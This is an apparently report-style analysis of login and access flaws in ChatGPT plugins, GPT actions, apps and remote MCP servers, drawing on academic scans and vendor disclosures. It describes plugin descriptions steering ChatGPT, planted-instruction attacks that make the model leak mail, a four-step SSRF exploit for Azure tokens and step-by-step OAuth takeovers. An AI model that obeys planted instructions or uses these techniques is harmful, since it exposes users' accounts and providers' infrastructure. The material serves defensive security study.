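Rehberger and Salt Labs found flaws by examining a few plugins by hand. Two academic groups surveyed the whole store. Yan and colleagues at the University of Queensland tried to call each plugin's server without going through ChatGPT. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner read the plugins' documentation and tried out the suspicious ones in a chat. Both groups found weaknesses, but neither found the account-linking flaws that Salt Labs was reporting to OpenAI and plugin developers in 2023.

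### Finding the manifests

Yan and colleagues collected the store entries of 1,038 plugins and then looked for each plugin's manifest. The manifest path was the same for every plugin, so a script only needed the domain. Ren (2024), a co-author of the study, explains in the master's thesis *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* how the group guessed the domain. Each store entry linked to the developer's legal information. The scripts shortened that link piece by piece and tried the standard manifest path on what was left.

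Yan and colleagues found 368 manifests. OpenAI had designed plugins to have publicly readable manifests, though Ren calls such files leaked. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in a reply to hoolirashmi in *Can we have the plugin Manifest file at location like*, ChatGPT could not install a plugin unless it found the manifest at the expected path. *Safeguarding Your ChatGPT Plugins*, a developer's guide on OpenAI's forum, warned that anyone could read the manifest and the API description, so neither should contain secrets. Three days after OpenAI announced plugins, a programmer started a project to look for the file on the million most popular websites, according to Ecosyste.ms.

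Iqbal and colleagues could download every plugin's manifest from OpenAI's store, so they didn't have to guess any addresses. The figure of 368 therefore reflects how often guessing worked and is a poor measure of how many manifests were public.

Ren treats many of the failures as a sign of protection. In the thesis, 518 plugins had no reachable manifest and another 104 returned a different page. Some developers may have allowed access only from OpenAI's servers, whose network addresses OpenAI published for that purpose. But the scripts may also have looked in the wrong place. The same reply to hoolirashmi advised developers to put the plugin, its API and the company's main website on separate subdomains, and a legal page on the main site would not reveal the other two.

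Guessing could also have matched a plugin with the wrong file. Ren reports that 17 plugins from the developer MixerBox, including a calculator, a calendar and a PDF reader, shared a single manifest. If their legal links led to the same website, the scripts would have found the same file 17 times, even if each plugin had its own manifest elsewhere.

### Calling the plugins from outside ChatGPT

The Queensland scripts used each plugin's manifest to find its API description, then used that description to build requests like ChatGPT's and sent them from outside ChatGPT. They switched between servers and network addresses to check the results. A plugin counted as accessible if it returned valid data.

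By this measure, 173 plugins were accessible. Of these, 141 required no further authentication, 24 should have required a token but answered without a valid one, and eight accepted a leaked token.

The 141 open plugins are the least worrying. A weather service, for example, can answer anyone without harming its users, although strangers may run up the developer's costs. Ren argues that developers sometimes underestimate how sensitive their data is. This is plausible, but the count alone doesn't show how often it happened.

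The 24 are clearer failures, because in each case the developer had declared a login that the server did not enforce. PluginLab made a similar mistake when it issued authorization codes without checking who was requesting them.

The eight may have resulted from developers confusing two values. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Service level authentication*, developers could give ChatGPT a client secret when installing the plugin, and ChatGPT would use it to identify itself to the plugin's server. The manifest contained a different value, a verification token, described in the forum guide as a way for OpenAI to verify the plugin's creator. This token was not meant to give access to the API, and a developer whose server accepted it as a credential had in effect published the password. One developer in the thread could not work out how to start the step for entering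 the client secret, so such mistakes would not be surprising. According to Ren, the token also never changed, so anyone who copied it could keep using it.

These findings don't establish that the researchers reached a user's private data. Without a user's token, the server can't determine whose account to open unless the request itself identifies the user. Ren gives no example of a request that returned private data.

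### Which total to divide by

The 173 accessible plugins were 17 percent of the 1,038 in the store, or 47 percent of the 368 with readable manifests. Ren's thesis starts from slightly different totals, 1,033 plugins and 373 manifests. It gives the number of failed plugins as 172 in one place and 159 in another, while the reasons for failure add up to 173. The success rate among tested plugins therefore ranges from 50 to 52 percent, depending on the passage.

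Ren also divides the accessible plugins by login type and gets 141, 27 and 5 instead of 141, 24 and 8. In one passage, Ren describes the 27 as relying on a verification token and the five as relying on a login through another company. In another, the 27 used OAuth and the five used a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The table follows the second description and includes the results of a later recheck.

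| Login type | Plugins tested | Accessible at first | Accessible at the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 141 | 89 |
| OAuth | 70 | 27 | 17 |
| Bearer token | 34 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 343 | 173 | 109 |

Of the 104 plugins that used OAuth or a bearer token, 32 (31 percent) returned valid data to an unauthorized caller. This rate is more useful because it excludes plugins that never asked for a login. The 32 are far fewer than the headline figure of 173, but a missing check matters more in plugins that ask for a login.

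The true rate could be higher. Only 58 requests failed for lack of authorization. Another 66 had errors such as the wrong format, and 49 hit a limit on the number of requests. Ren acknowledges that the scripts could not always build the exact request an API expected. A server that rejected a badly formed request might have accepted a correct one, so the scan doesn't show that all the remaining plugins were secure.

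The OAuth plugins' manifests also had a scope field for the access requested. Nearly half of these plugins left it empty or unclear, and about one in eight requested very broad access, such as permission to use every function. The field covers only ChatGPT's access to the plugin, so it would not show what access a plugin like Branchline, the invented example from the first section, had obtained at GitHub.

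### The April 2024 recheck and the plugins that became GPTs

When Yan and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the matter was out of its scope. The affected servers belonged to other companies, but OpenAI had reviewed the plugins and offered them to its users.

When the group ran its scripts again in April 2024, the number of readable manifests had fallen from 368 to 282, and the number of accessible plugins from 173 to 109. Ren presents the decline as a security improvement that followed the report. That may be partly right, but plugin chats ended on 9 April, and some developers had probably switched their servers off. The recheck can't distinguish repaired servers from abandoned ones. Many of the servers were still running and open to outside requests after the plugin store closed.

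Yan and colleagues also found that 417 of the plugins, or 40 percent, continued as GPTs. If a developer connected the GPT to the plugin's server, any access check missing from that server would still be missing. It is uncertain how many GPTs used the same server, because a GPT doesn't need an outside one. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), a later study with the same first author, separates GPTs that contain only instructions or uploaded files from those with actions, and only GPTs with actions contact an outside service.

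Repeating the scan on GPTs was harder because the new store showed only search results, whereas the plugin store had listed every plugin alphabetically. OpenAI provided no API for collecting GPTs, so *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) relied on lists from other websites. A full inventory became possible again with ChatGPT's later app directory, which *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) crawled on 4 May 2026.

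### Reading manifests and trying out plugins

Iqbal and colleagues began by listing possible attacks. They took some from earlier research on websites, phones and smart-home devices, and identified the rest by working out how a plugin, a user and the platform could each harm the others. They then grouped the attacks into a taxonomy by the attacker's goal and the parties involved.

They then went through the manifests and API descriptions by hand, noting what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it required a linked account. If one of the attacks looked possible, they installed the plugin and used the relevant function in ChatGPT. They revised the taxonomy when they discovered a new attack or found that an attack they had imagined would not work. All of this took place between 6 June and 31 July 2023.

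The researchers examined what a plugin could do if its developer were malicious or someone had broken into its server. They did not carry out any attacks or look for vulnerabilities in honest plugins. They considered submitting a harmful plugin to test OpenAI's review, but decided against it because real users might have installed it.

#### Account hijacking and abuse of authorization

Iqbal and colleagues count 27 plugins that showed a capability for risky behaviour under the heading of hijacking a user's account at another service, which does not mean that these plugins hijacked accounts. A plugin could show a fake login page, misuse access that the user had granted, recommend a link to a fake site, or imitate another plugin. The researchers don't divide the 27 among these four methods.

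The detailed evidence is about plugins that imitate others. The store listed two Upskillr plugins with the same code, one hosted at upskillr.ai and the other at bestviewsreviews.com. A user who chose the wrong one could have given their login details to a stranger. The researchers tried the second version, but its server didn't respond, and they couldn't tell whether anyone had meant harm. They found one other duplicated plugin, Scraper.

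They argue that plugins could abuse authorization but report no observed case. A plugin that manages GitHub code or creates Spotify playlists needs access to the user's account there, and a dishonest developer could use that access for something else. The argument is sound, because OAuth can limit what a token gives access to but not what its holder uses that access for.

#### How plugins influenced a chat

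The researchers also tested how plugins affected ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT normally answered in the language of the question. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, included an instruction to reply only in English. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered in English a question asked in Urdu, even though it had not called the plugin.

Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use its plugin for any travel question. When the researchers enabled it alongside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

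Other tests tracked which data from the chat reached plugins. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, received login credentials that had appeared in the conversation. The assistant Magic could arrange travel and, according to the information it gave ChatGPT, did not need users' names or email addresses. The researchers entered a name, email address, date of birth and health problems before asking for help with a trip, and ChatGPT sent all of these details to Magic.

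The Salt Labs attack relied on a plugin's description to make ChatGPT forward the victim's messages. Iqbal and colleagues observed both parts of this separately, with ordinary plugins from the store. ChatGPT followed a plugin's description in a chat where it had not called that plugin, and it sent a plugin personal details that the plugin had not asked for. They did not combine the two in an attack, so the attack's success rate is still unknown.

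### What the scans could not reach

The Queensland scripts sent requests straight to plugin servers, without prompting ChatGPT. This let them find open files and missing access checks, which a tester could not have tested directly by sending prompts through ChatGPT. It also meant they could not find cross-plugin request forgery.

The scan did not test account linking either. A login is secure only if the authorization code, browser session and user belong together, and the scan had none of these. Ren had planned to follow the whole OAuth redirection but reported only whether a plugin's API responded. The thesis acknowledges that a single request can miss flaws that take several steps to appear.

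The scans could not reach ChatGPT's guessable `state` value because the callback that should have checked it was on OpenAI's own server. PluginLab's flaw was on a server that issued codes to the plugin's login page. ChatGPT did not request these codes during a chat, so the API description would not normally have listed the request. Even a scanner that found the right address would have needed a real member's identifier to get a code.

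A scan could have come closer to testing for the Kesem AI fault. An OAuth plugin's manifest contained the address of its login page, so a script could have built a login link for every such plugin and replaced ChatGPT's callback with another address. But the script would have had to log in to each plugin to see where the authorization code went.

Iqbal and colleagues used plugins through ChatGPT, but they considered the login mainly as a way for a malicious plugin to steal passwords with a fake page. During their study, Salt Labs found the flaw in ChatGPT's callback, which an outsider could exploit by sending a link. The study's account-hijacking category focused instead on what plugins themselves might do.

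In 2026 OpenAI has developers authorize an account before it scans the server behind one of its newer plugins, so that the scan can reach functions that require a login. Finding a flaw like PluginLab's would also require a second account, to test whether the first account can obtain a code for the second.

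## GPT actions: what changed after plugins, and the 2025 server-side request forgery

OpenAI had offered GPT actions for five months when plugin chats ended in April 2024. Like a plugin, an action calls an outside service through an API that its builder describes in an OpenAPI file, so a developer could reuse a plugin's server, including any flaws in it. The main changes were who chose the service and when ChatGPT asked the user for approval.

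### Who chooses the services

Plugin users picked their own combination of plugins from the store, and ChatGPT could call any plugin enabled in the chat. With a GPT, the builder chooses the services, and everyone who opens the GPT gets the same ones. The builder supplies the OpenAPI file in an editor and selects a login method. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, a GPT can use actions or apps (ChatGPT's ready-made connections to services such as Gmail and GitHub), but not both.

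This makes the Zapier attack harder to set up. It relied on users who had enabled both an email plugin and a web-reading plugin from different developers. In a GPT, one builder would have to combine the two, which is still possible because a GPT can have both web search and an action that reads the user's mail.

A conversation can also involve more than one service when a user switches GPTs partway through. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that users of the web version can type @ to bring a GPT into an existing conversation, and that the conversation's context is kept. If ChatGPT has already read a page with planted instructions, those instructions would presumably still be in the conversation when the new GPT takes over, and the new GPT could follow them using its own actions.

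The change reduces the harm from a forced login like the one Salt Labs found. An attacker's plugin joined the victim's other plugins, but an action works only through its own GPT, so the attacker would still have to get the victim to use that GPT. GPTs also don't use ChatGPT's saved memories or earlier conversations, so a malicious one has less to collect at the start.

Builders have more control inside their own GPT than plugin developers had, because they write its main instructions as well as the descriptions of its actions. ChatGPT may also send parts of a conversation to an action's server, which the builder may run, although OpenAI tells users that builders cannot view their conversations.

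OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* advises builders not to write descriptions that promote an action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service, such as an instruction to offer a to-do list whenever the user mentions a task. Expedia's plugin description, which directed every travel question to the plugin, would have gone against this advice. OpenAI also limits each API endpoint's description to 300 characters and each parameter's to 700, but a short instruction can still influence the model.

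### Setting up the login

Plugin developers declared the login method in the manifest, whereas GPT builders select it in the editor. The options are no login (the default), an API key, or OAuth.

An API key is a secret that the builder enters once and ChatGPT uses for everyone, so the outside service can recognize the GPT but not the individual user. To connect personal accounts, the builder needs OAuth and must enter a client ID, a client secret, the login and token addresses, and the scope of access. Users see a "Sign in" button when a message first calls the action. After they sign in, ChatGPT attaches their own token to each request.

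OpenAI requires an action's login addresses to be on the same domain as its API, except for Google, Microsoft and Adobe logins. Without this rule, a malicious builder could combine GitHub's login with an API on their own server, and ChatGPT would send users' GitHub tokens to that server. As OpenAI words the exception, a builder could still do this with a Google login, although the user would first see Google's consent page.

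The rule would not protect users of a service like Branchline, the invented GitHub plugin, from faults in its own login server.

In OpenAI's example of exchanging an authorization code for a token, ChatGPT sends the client secret and the `redirect_uri` but no PKCE verifier. Going by this example, a developer could check the `redirect_uri` a second time but could not rely on PKCE.

### When ChatGPT asks the user

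In 2023 OpenAI left confirmation to plugin developers. For actions, ChatGPT itself shows the confirmation prompt, and the builder influences it through the `x-openai-isConsequential` property in the OpenAPI file. The builder can set this property separately for each operation, such as reading or updating a to-do list.

| Value | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| `true` | Asks before every call, with no "always allow" button |
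| `false` | Shows an "always allow" button |
| Not set | Treats GET requests as `false` and all others as `true` |

OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. The default would also have required a prompt before Chat with Code made changes to GitHub, if it made them with POST requests. The prompt is part of ChatGPT's interface, so a web page should not be able to remove it by telling the model not to ask for permission. Rehberger had asked OpenAI for this kind of control after the Zapier attack.

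The default gives weaker protection when an action reads data. Suppose Ines uses a GPT that retrieves her email with a GET request, and she clicks "always allow". A planted instruction could later make the GPT read her mail without another confirmation prompt. The builder could prevent this by setting the property to `true`, but Ines would then have to confirm every time she asked about her mail.

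Builders can also relax the confirmation rule for requests that change something. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user marked a POST request as not consequential and reported that it worked. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same property, and Microsoft advises developers to set it to `true` (consequential) for any action with side effects in the outside system. But a builder who finds the prompts annoying has a reason to set it to `false`.

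The setting also can't distinguish between actions that share an API address. With a single address like Chat with Code's, a developer who wanted users to read files without interruption would also have let them permanently approve publishing repositories.

### Salt Labs' assessment

When Salt Labs published its plugin findings in March 2024, Carmel called GPTs "a major improvement over Plugins" and wrote that they addressed most of the concerns in the article, mainly because ChatGPT now warned users each time it sent data to an outside company.

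The warning helps against a malicious plugin that collects a user's messages. It does much less against the account takeovers at PluginLab and Kesem AI, where the attacker used a stolen code on their own ChatGPT account, so any warning would have appeared on the attacker's screen. Preventing those takeovers still required each developer to secure the login server.

Carmel also wrote that Salt Labs had found a vulnerability in several third-party GPTs, promised to describe it in a follow-up, and hinted that GPTs had not fully solved the problem. Salt Labs does not appear to have published that follow-up. Carmel's next post, as listed on the Security Boulevard page for *Over 1 Million websites are at risk of sensitive information leakage*, is about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code inside someone else's web page. Without the promised details, there is no way to tell whether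 the flaw in GPTs was one of the old login mistakes or something new.

### How an action reached OpenAI's own cloud

Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found a different kind of flaw while building a GPT and disclosed it in November 2025. It allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly. Companies often run internal services that accept requests from their own machines but not from the public. The forged request comes from one of those machines, so the internal service may accept it.

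Any feature that loads a user-supplied address carries a risk of server-side request forgery. In a GPT action, the builder supplies the address and OpenAI's servers send the requests. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, OpenAI did not properly check those addresses.

Krut targeted the Instance Metadata Service in Azure, the Microsoft cloud that OpenAI was using. This service gives programs information about the machine they run on. It can also give them an access token for other cloud services, so developers don't have to store a password in the program. Its fixed address, `169.254.169.254`, works only from inside the cloud machine.

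Two restrictions should have made the metadata service hard to reach through an action. OpenAI required actions to use encrypted HTTPS, but the service uses plain HTTP. The service also answers only requests that include the header `Metadata: true` (a labelled line of information), and according to OpenAI's production notes, actions do not support custom headers.

Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, identifies redirects and headers as the way past these restrictions. In outline, the attack worked like this:

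1. The builder gives the action an ordinary HTTPS address on a server they control, which OpenAI accepts.
2. When OpenAI's server calls that address, the builder's server replies with a redirect to the metadata service. OpenAI's server follows it to the internal HTTP address.
3. The builder has selected API key authentication, which allows them to choose the name of the header that carries the key. They name the header `Metadata` and enter `true` as the key, so OpenAI's server sends exactly the header that Azure requires.
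4. The metadata service accepts the request and returns an access token for the identity of OpenAI's machine. The builder receives it as the action's response.

Azure requires the header because an attacker who controls only a request's address usually can't add one. OpenAI's login settings let the builder add it. The ban on custom headers didn't prevent this, because the header counted as part of the API key login.

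Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty program. OpenAI rated it high severity and quickly patched it. The token could have given an attacker access to the Azure infrastructure behind ChatGPT, but how much access would have depended on the machine's permissions. SecurityWeek does not report that anyone used the flaw to break in.

It is unclear whether OpenAI paid Krut. The company had offered up to $100,000 for critical flaws since May 2025, but the highest reward it had publicly listed since then was $5,000, and the average over the previous three months was below $800.

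OpenAI's patch had to do more than check the address entered in the editor, because that address was harmless. A server can prevent this attack by checking the destination again after every redirect and refusing internal addresses. Blocking the `Metadata` header would add protection for Azure, but other internal services may not require a header.

### How this differs from cross-plugin request forgery

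Both are confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse its legitimate access. In the Zapier attack, a malicious page caused the model to use a permission that belonged to the user. Krut instead used the network position and cloud identity of OpenAI's server, so the possible victims included OpenAI itself, and no user had to link an account or visit a malicious page.

Krut also didn't have to manipulate a model, because the builder defined the action and wanted it to run. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would have made no difference, and neither would a confirmation prompt, since the attacker would have been the person clicking "Allow". The flaw was in ordinary server code that handled a web address and a header.

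To find the flaw, Krut needed an account that could build GPTs, a web server that could send redirects, and some knowledge of Azure. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck called it a "textbook example" of how a small gap in checking can expose a cloud system. OWASP, a foundation that publishes web security guidance, has listed server-side request forgery among the ten main web application risks since 2021.

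### The retirement of GPTs and their actions

As of 5 December 2026, existing actions still work, but OpenAI plans to retire GPTs. The standard date is 11 December 2026, but workspaces that meet the US government's FedRAMP rules for cloud security, and some with an approved extension, have until 11 February 2027. On 1 December, Komando (2026) still advised readers in *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems* to save their GPTs before the deadline.

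OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the retirement affects every ChatGPT plan, though the details may vary. People with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and affected Enterprise workspaces lost that ability on 26 October. A public GPT built in an affected Enterprise workspace will follow that workspace's dates, even for people who use it from a personal account.

OpenAI recommends replacing GPTs with its new plugins. It also offers business teams workspace agents, which can continue long tasks in the cloud. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) calls these agents "an evolution of GPTs".

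Custom actions do not move to a new plugin automatically. OpenAI tells builders to set up and test a replacement connection first. If a developer builds a new MCP server for this but keeps the old login server, ChatGPT's stricter requirements for MCP logins would apply, but any faulty check on the developer's side could remain.

### Linking accounts to apps

OpenAI now uses the term "apps" for both the connections it provides, such as Gmail and GitHub, and custom ones that a company connects through its own MCP server. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how they work for business customers. An administrator first makes an app available in the company's workspace. In most cases, each user then links their own account through OAuth and approves the access requested. The main exception is a type of app that copies content into a search index. An administrator can authorize this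 type for everyone. Installing a new plugin doesn't grant access by itself, because the apps inside it keep their own logins.

ChatGPT keeps access tokens out of the text the model receives, so an attacker can't obtain one just by planting instructions that tell the model to reveal it. This protection is useful, but it doesn't prevent attacks like Rehberger's, which only required the model to call a tool, with ChatGPT attaching the token to the call.

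Another check compares the linked account with the workspace. A company can claim its email domain, and then only its approved workspaces can connect accounts from that domain. If an employee tries to link the company's SharePoint files to a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI rejects the connection after the login. This rule did not apply to GitHub when OpenAI first published the whitepaper, but it does now.

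OpenAI presents this as a way to keep employees from moving company data into personal accounts. It should also block some session fixation attacks, which give the attacker's ChatGPT account access to the victim's account on another service. If the attacker used a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI would see the victim's company address and refuse the link. The check doesn't block these attacks when the attacker is in the same workspace or the victim links a personal email account.

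### Approving what apps do

OpenAI states that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before an app changes anything in an outside system. But it also lets business administrators choose among four approaches to confirmation:

- ask before every read and write
- allow reads and ask before writes
- ask only before important or potentially sensitive actions
- allow broader use, subject to OpenAI's other protections

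The last two options seem to allow some writes without a confirmation prompt, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they fit with the general rule. Only the first option reliably gives the user a chance to stop an attack that only reads data, like the Zapier attack.

Administrators can also limit the values that the model may send to a tool, for example by restricting outgoing email to approved domains or a GitHub tool to the company's own repositories. Software enforces these limits, so a planted instruction can't override them. A rule that lets the model search only mail from approved senders could have kept ShadowLeak's malicious email out of the conversation, unless the attacker could send from an approved address. But the administrator has to anticipate the danger, and the rule may also block legitimate requests.

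Developers could change the old plugins after OpenAI had reviewed them, and new functions in apps raise the same problem. If an administrator enables all of an app's read and write actions, ChatGPT also turns on a setting that automatically enables any actions the developer adds later. The administrator can turn this setting off and review new actions individually. For custom MCP apps, OpenAI lists administrator approval of new or changed tools as a safeguard.

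Companies can also export a log of the requests ChatGPT sends to apps and the responses it receives. This would help them investigate an attack like the one on Zapier, in which the planted text included an instruction to print nothing. Such an instruction can hide a call from the chat, but the call still appears in the log. OpenAI keeps each log file for only 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to save its own copies.

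OpenAI screens custom MCP apps for policy violations, blocks known malicious domains and monitors calls to the apps' tools. But it does not vet the apps, and it advises companies to connect only to servers they know and trust. The operator of each MCP server decides how its login works.

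## The same login faults in MCP servers, tested in 2025 and 2026

An MCP server, much like a plugin's server in 2023, offers functions that an AI application can call. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, and others run remotely on the internet. If a remote server needs the user's account at another service, the user usually links that account through OAuth. ChatGPT, Claude and many programming tools can connect to remote servers. In July 2026 Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers, used by millions of people every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

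The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to have a login. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth and required AI applications to use PKCE, which made MCP's login rules stricter than those for plugins had been. Researchers who tested real servers in 2025 and 2026 found some of the 2023 faults again, along with new ones. Most of the new faults arose because MCP servers have to work with unknown applications.

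### Why MCP servers accept unknown applications

A plugin developer in 2023 knew that ChatGPT would be the OAuth client and could enter ChatGPT's callback URL in the login server's settings. An MCP server may have to work with an application its developer has never heard of. The user pastes the server's address into the application, and the two must start a login without having been configured for each other.

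MCP's original solution was dynamic client registration. The application sends the login server its name and callback address, and the server returns a client ID, usually without checking who is asking. Kenton Varda, an engineer whom Willison quoted in November 2025, said practically nobody had implemented this part of OAuth before MCP.

Open registration weakens the `redirect_uri` check because an attacker can register their own address beforehand, and the address will then pass even the exact comparison that would have protected Kesem AI's users. The attacker can also give the application a familiar name, which matters because the page where the user approves access may be their only chance to notice the attack. In August 2025 the Model Context Protocol's maintainers warned that a malicious application could appear on that page as Claude Desktop.

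An attacker can also register a false callback for ordinary phishing. They register a phishing site as the callback and send someone a deliberately faulty login link. The link begins with the login server's real address, but the server responds to the error by sending the browser to the phishing site. Aaron Parecki pointed to existing OAuth guidance on this attack in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, an IETF mailing-list discussion from December 2025.

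### How a skipped approval page led to one-click takeovers

Many companies didn't want open registration on their main login systems. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* tested 660 login servers and found that only 27 supported it. Companies often worked around this by putting an MCP server between AI applications and their login server. The MCP server accepted registrations from the applications and issued codes to them, but it used a single, permanent client ID at the company's login server.

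Suppose that Branchline, the invented GitHub plugin from the first section, is now an MCP server of this kind. GitHub sees every application that connects through it as Branchline. Ines has already approved Branchline for one application, so GitHub may skip its approval page the next time, even if the request comes from a different one. An attacker can use this to get into her account:

1. The attacker registers an application with Branchline and gives their own site as its callback.
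2. They send Ines a link that starts a Branchline login for that application.
3. Ines clicks it. Branchline sends her browser to GitHub, which recognizes Branchline and returns a code without asking her anything.
4. Branchline issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's site.
5. The attacker exchanges this code for a token that opens Ines's Branchline account.

PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker wrote the login link.

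Branchline could add its own approval page showing the new application's name and callback, but Obsidian Security found a way around this too. The attacker opens the link themselves, approves their own application, and stops when Branchline redirects them to GitHub. They then send Ines the GitHub link, so she never sees Branchline's approval page. To prevent this, Branchline has to tie the `state` value to a cookie in the browser that gave the approval, and reject the login if it returns in a different browser.

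The attack still works if the attacker can plant that cookie in Ines's browser. Obsidian Security demonstrated this on Wix's MCP server, using a subdomain of Wix's site to set the cookie. The researchers only simulated control of the subdomain by changing a setting on their own computer, so a real attacker would first have needed another flaw to gain that control. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents this, because browsers don't let a subdomain set such a cookie for the main site.

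The payments company Square had an approval page on its MCP server, but attackers could still skip it. One click by anyone who had previously authorized the server gave the attacker access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details. Square had already received a report of the problem and had restricted the callbacks that new applications could register. Applications registered before the fix kept their old callbacks, so the attack still worked with those applications.

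Another company, which Obsidian Security does not name, had no approval page. Its MCP server put the application's callback address inside the `state` value without protecting it from changes. An attacker could replace it with their own address and send the victim the link, without registering an application. The token the attacker received contained the victim's username and access key, which also worked directly on the company's API.

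Obsidian Security reported these flaws in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed them in late September. Obsidian sells protection for business software and doesn't say how many MCP servers it tried to attack, so its cases don't show how common the flaws were. The protocol's maintainers described the skipped-approval attack step by step in their November 2025 security guidance (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

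The same fault later turned up in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), FastMCP's GitHub login didn't properly check that the user had consented, and GitHub skipped its own consent page for applications the user had already approved. FastMCP's developers fixed this in version 3.2.0. As with PluginLab, the faulty code was in a shared framework, so it could affect many servers.

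### From 7,973 servers to 119

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) was the first attempt to measure such faults across many servers. The team found 28,715 possible addresses through FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines on the public internet. They used a script to send each address MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't a real MCP server.

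Only 119 servers remained for the login tests:

| Reason for leaving servers out | Left out | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 4,740 |
| Fixed token or API key instead of OAuth | 2,312 | 2,428 |
| OAuth without open registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicates of other servers | 387 | 731 |
| No login required after all | 32 | 699 |
| Enterprise access controls | 316 | 383 |
| Failed connections or other technical failures | 207 | 176 |
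| Registration address did not work | 50 | 126 |
| Login finished without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

The researchers looked at a random selection of the servers with no login, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers chose servers with open registration because their program could register with these automatically. Registering by hand with the other 1,310 would have taken too long. Because all 119 servers were chosen this way, they don't show how common open registration is. Among all the servers with OAuth, 46 percent advertised it.

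Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested, but this doesn't show that every MCP server has one. The 119 are about 5 percent of those with OAuth, and they are not a random sample. The 316 behind enterprise access controls may have had more careful logins, or their operators may have relied on those controls and neglected the logins. FOFA and Shodan can also miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which large companies often use.

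### Testing a login from start to finish

The researchers connected to each server with VS Code Copilot, a programming assistant, and intercepted the traffic with Burp Suite, a tool for reading and changing web requests. They extended an existing Burp add-on that detected basic OAuth faults but couldn't follow a login through several services.

Their program first reconstructed each login from three messages: the request that starts it, the callback that carries the code, and the exchange of the code for a token. It used the `state` value to match the request with the callback, and the code to match the callback with the exchange. At 81 of the 119 servers, the user also had to log in to an outside service, much as AskTheCode's users had to log in to GitHub. The program told the two logins apart by where the callback was sent. A callback to the user's computer belonged to the AI application,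 and one to a remote address belonged to the MCP server.

Some faults, such as a missing `state` value, were visible in the recorded traffic. To find others, the program altered a request and checked whether the server still accepted it. It registered a false callback, changed the `redirect_uri`, removed the PKCE challenge, invented a client ID and tried to use the same authorization code twice.

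A person had to check the approval page, because the traffic didn't reliably show what a user would see. The researchers opened test links in a browser to see whether the page displayed the callback and any warning. They used their own accounts throughout and did not take over anyone else's.

The program raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each one and confirmed 325; the other 54 were false alarms. They also found one flaw that the program had missed because a server used an unusual parameter name. There may be others that both missed.

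Of the 54 false alarms, 43 occurred because the program followed at most five redirects and some servers checked the request only after that. These 43 included 25 false alarms about the `redirect_uri`, a fault that was real on 28 servers. Without the manual check, the automated scan would have greatly overstated how common this fault was.

### How often each fault appeared

Zhou and colleagues looked for nine faults:

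| Fault | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Open registration accepts any callback | 114 (96%) |
| PKCE is optional or can be weakened | 81 (68%) |
| Approval page does not show the callback | 72 (61%) |
| `redirect_uri` check is missing or too loose | 28 (24%) |
| Server accepts a client ID it never issued | 12 (10%) |
| Login to the outside service lacks PKCE | 12 (10%) |
| Attacker can change a callback stored in `state` | 7 (6%) |
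| Code works more than once | 6 (5%) |
| `state` is missing or predictable | 3 (3%) |

These numbers add up to 335, ten more than the 325 confirmed flaws. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the overall pattern.

The most common fault, letting an attacker register a false callback, doesn't allow a takeover by itself. The victim must still approve the application, or the server must skip that step. Approval is more likely when the server also has the second fault, an approval page that hides the callback. Of the 119 servers tested, 114 had the first fault and 72 had the second, so at least 67 had both.

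The 28 servers with faulty `redirect_uri` checks had the same flaw that Salt Labs found at Kesem AI. Fifteen accepted a different domain, as Kesem AI had. The other 13 were stricter but still accepted variations such as a nonexistent path. Their checks resembled the partial ones on some 2023 plugins.

The three servers with a weak `state` value had the same kind of fault as ChatGPT's guessable value in 2023. More than three servers probably mishandle `state`, because the program checked only whether the value was present and hard to predict. It didn't check whether the server tied the value to the user's browser, and the attack that skips the approval page relies on that protection being missing. The researchers used only one AI application, so their results don't show how well ChatGPT or other applications handle `state`.

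None of the nine tests would have found PluginLab's mistake of issuing a code for any user whose identifier appeared in the request. The researchers also assumed that the MCP server was honest, so they did not test for the cross-app attacks that begin when a user links a malicious server. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes how such a server could run commands on a user's computer during the login.

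### A takeover that combined two faults

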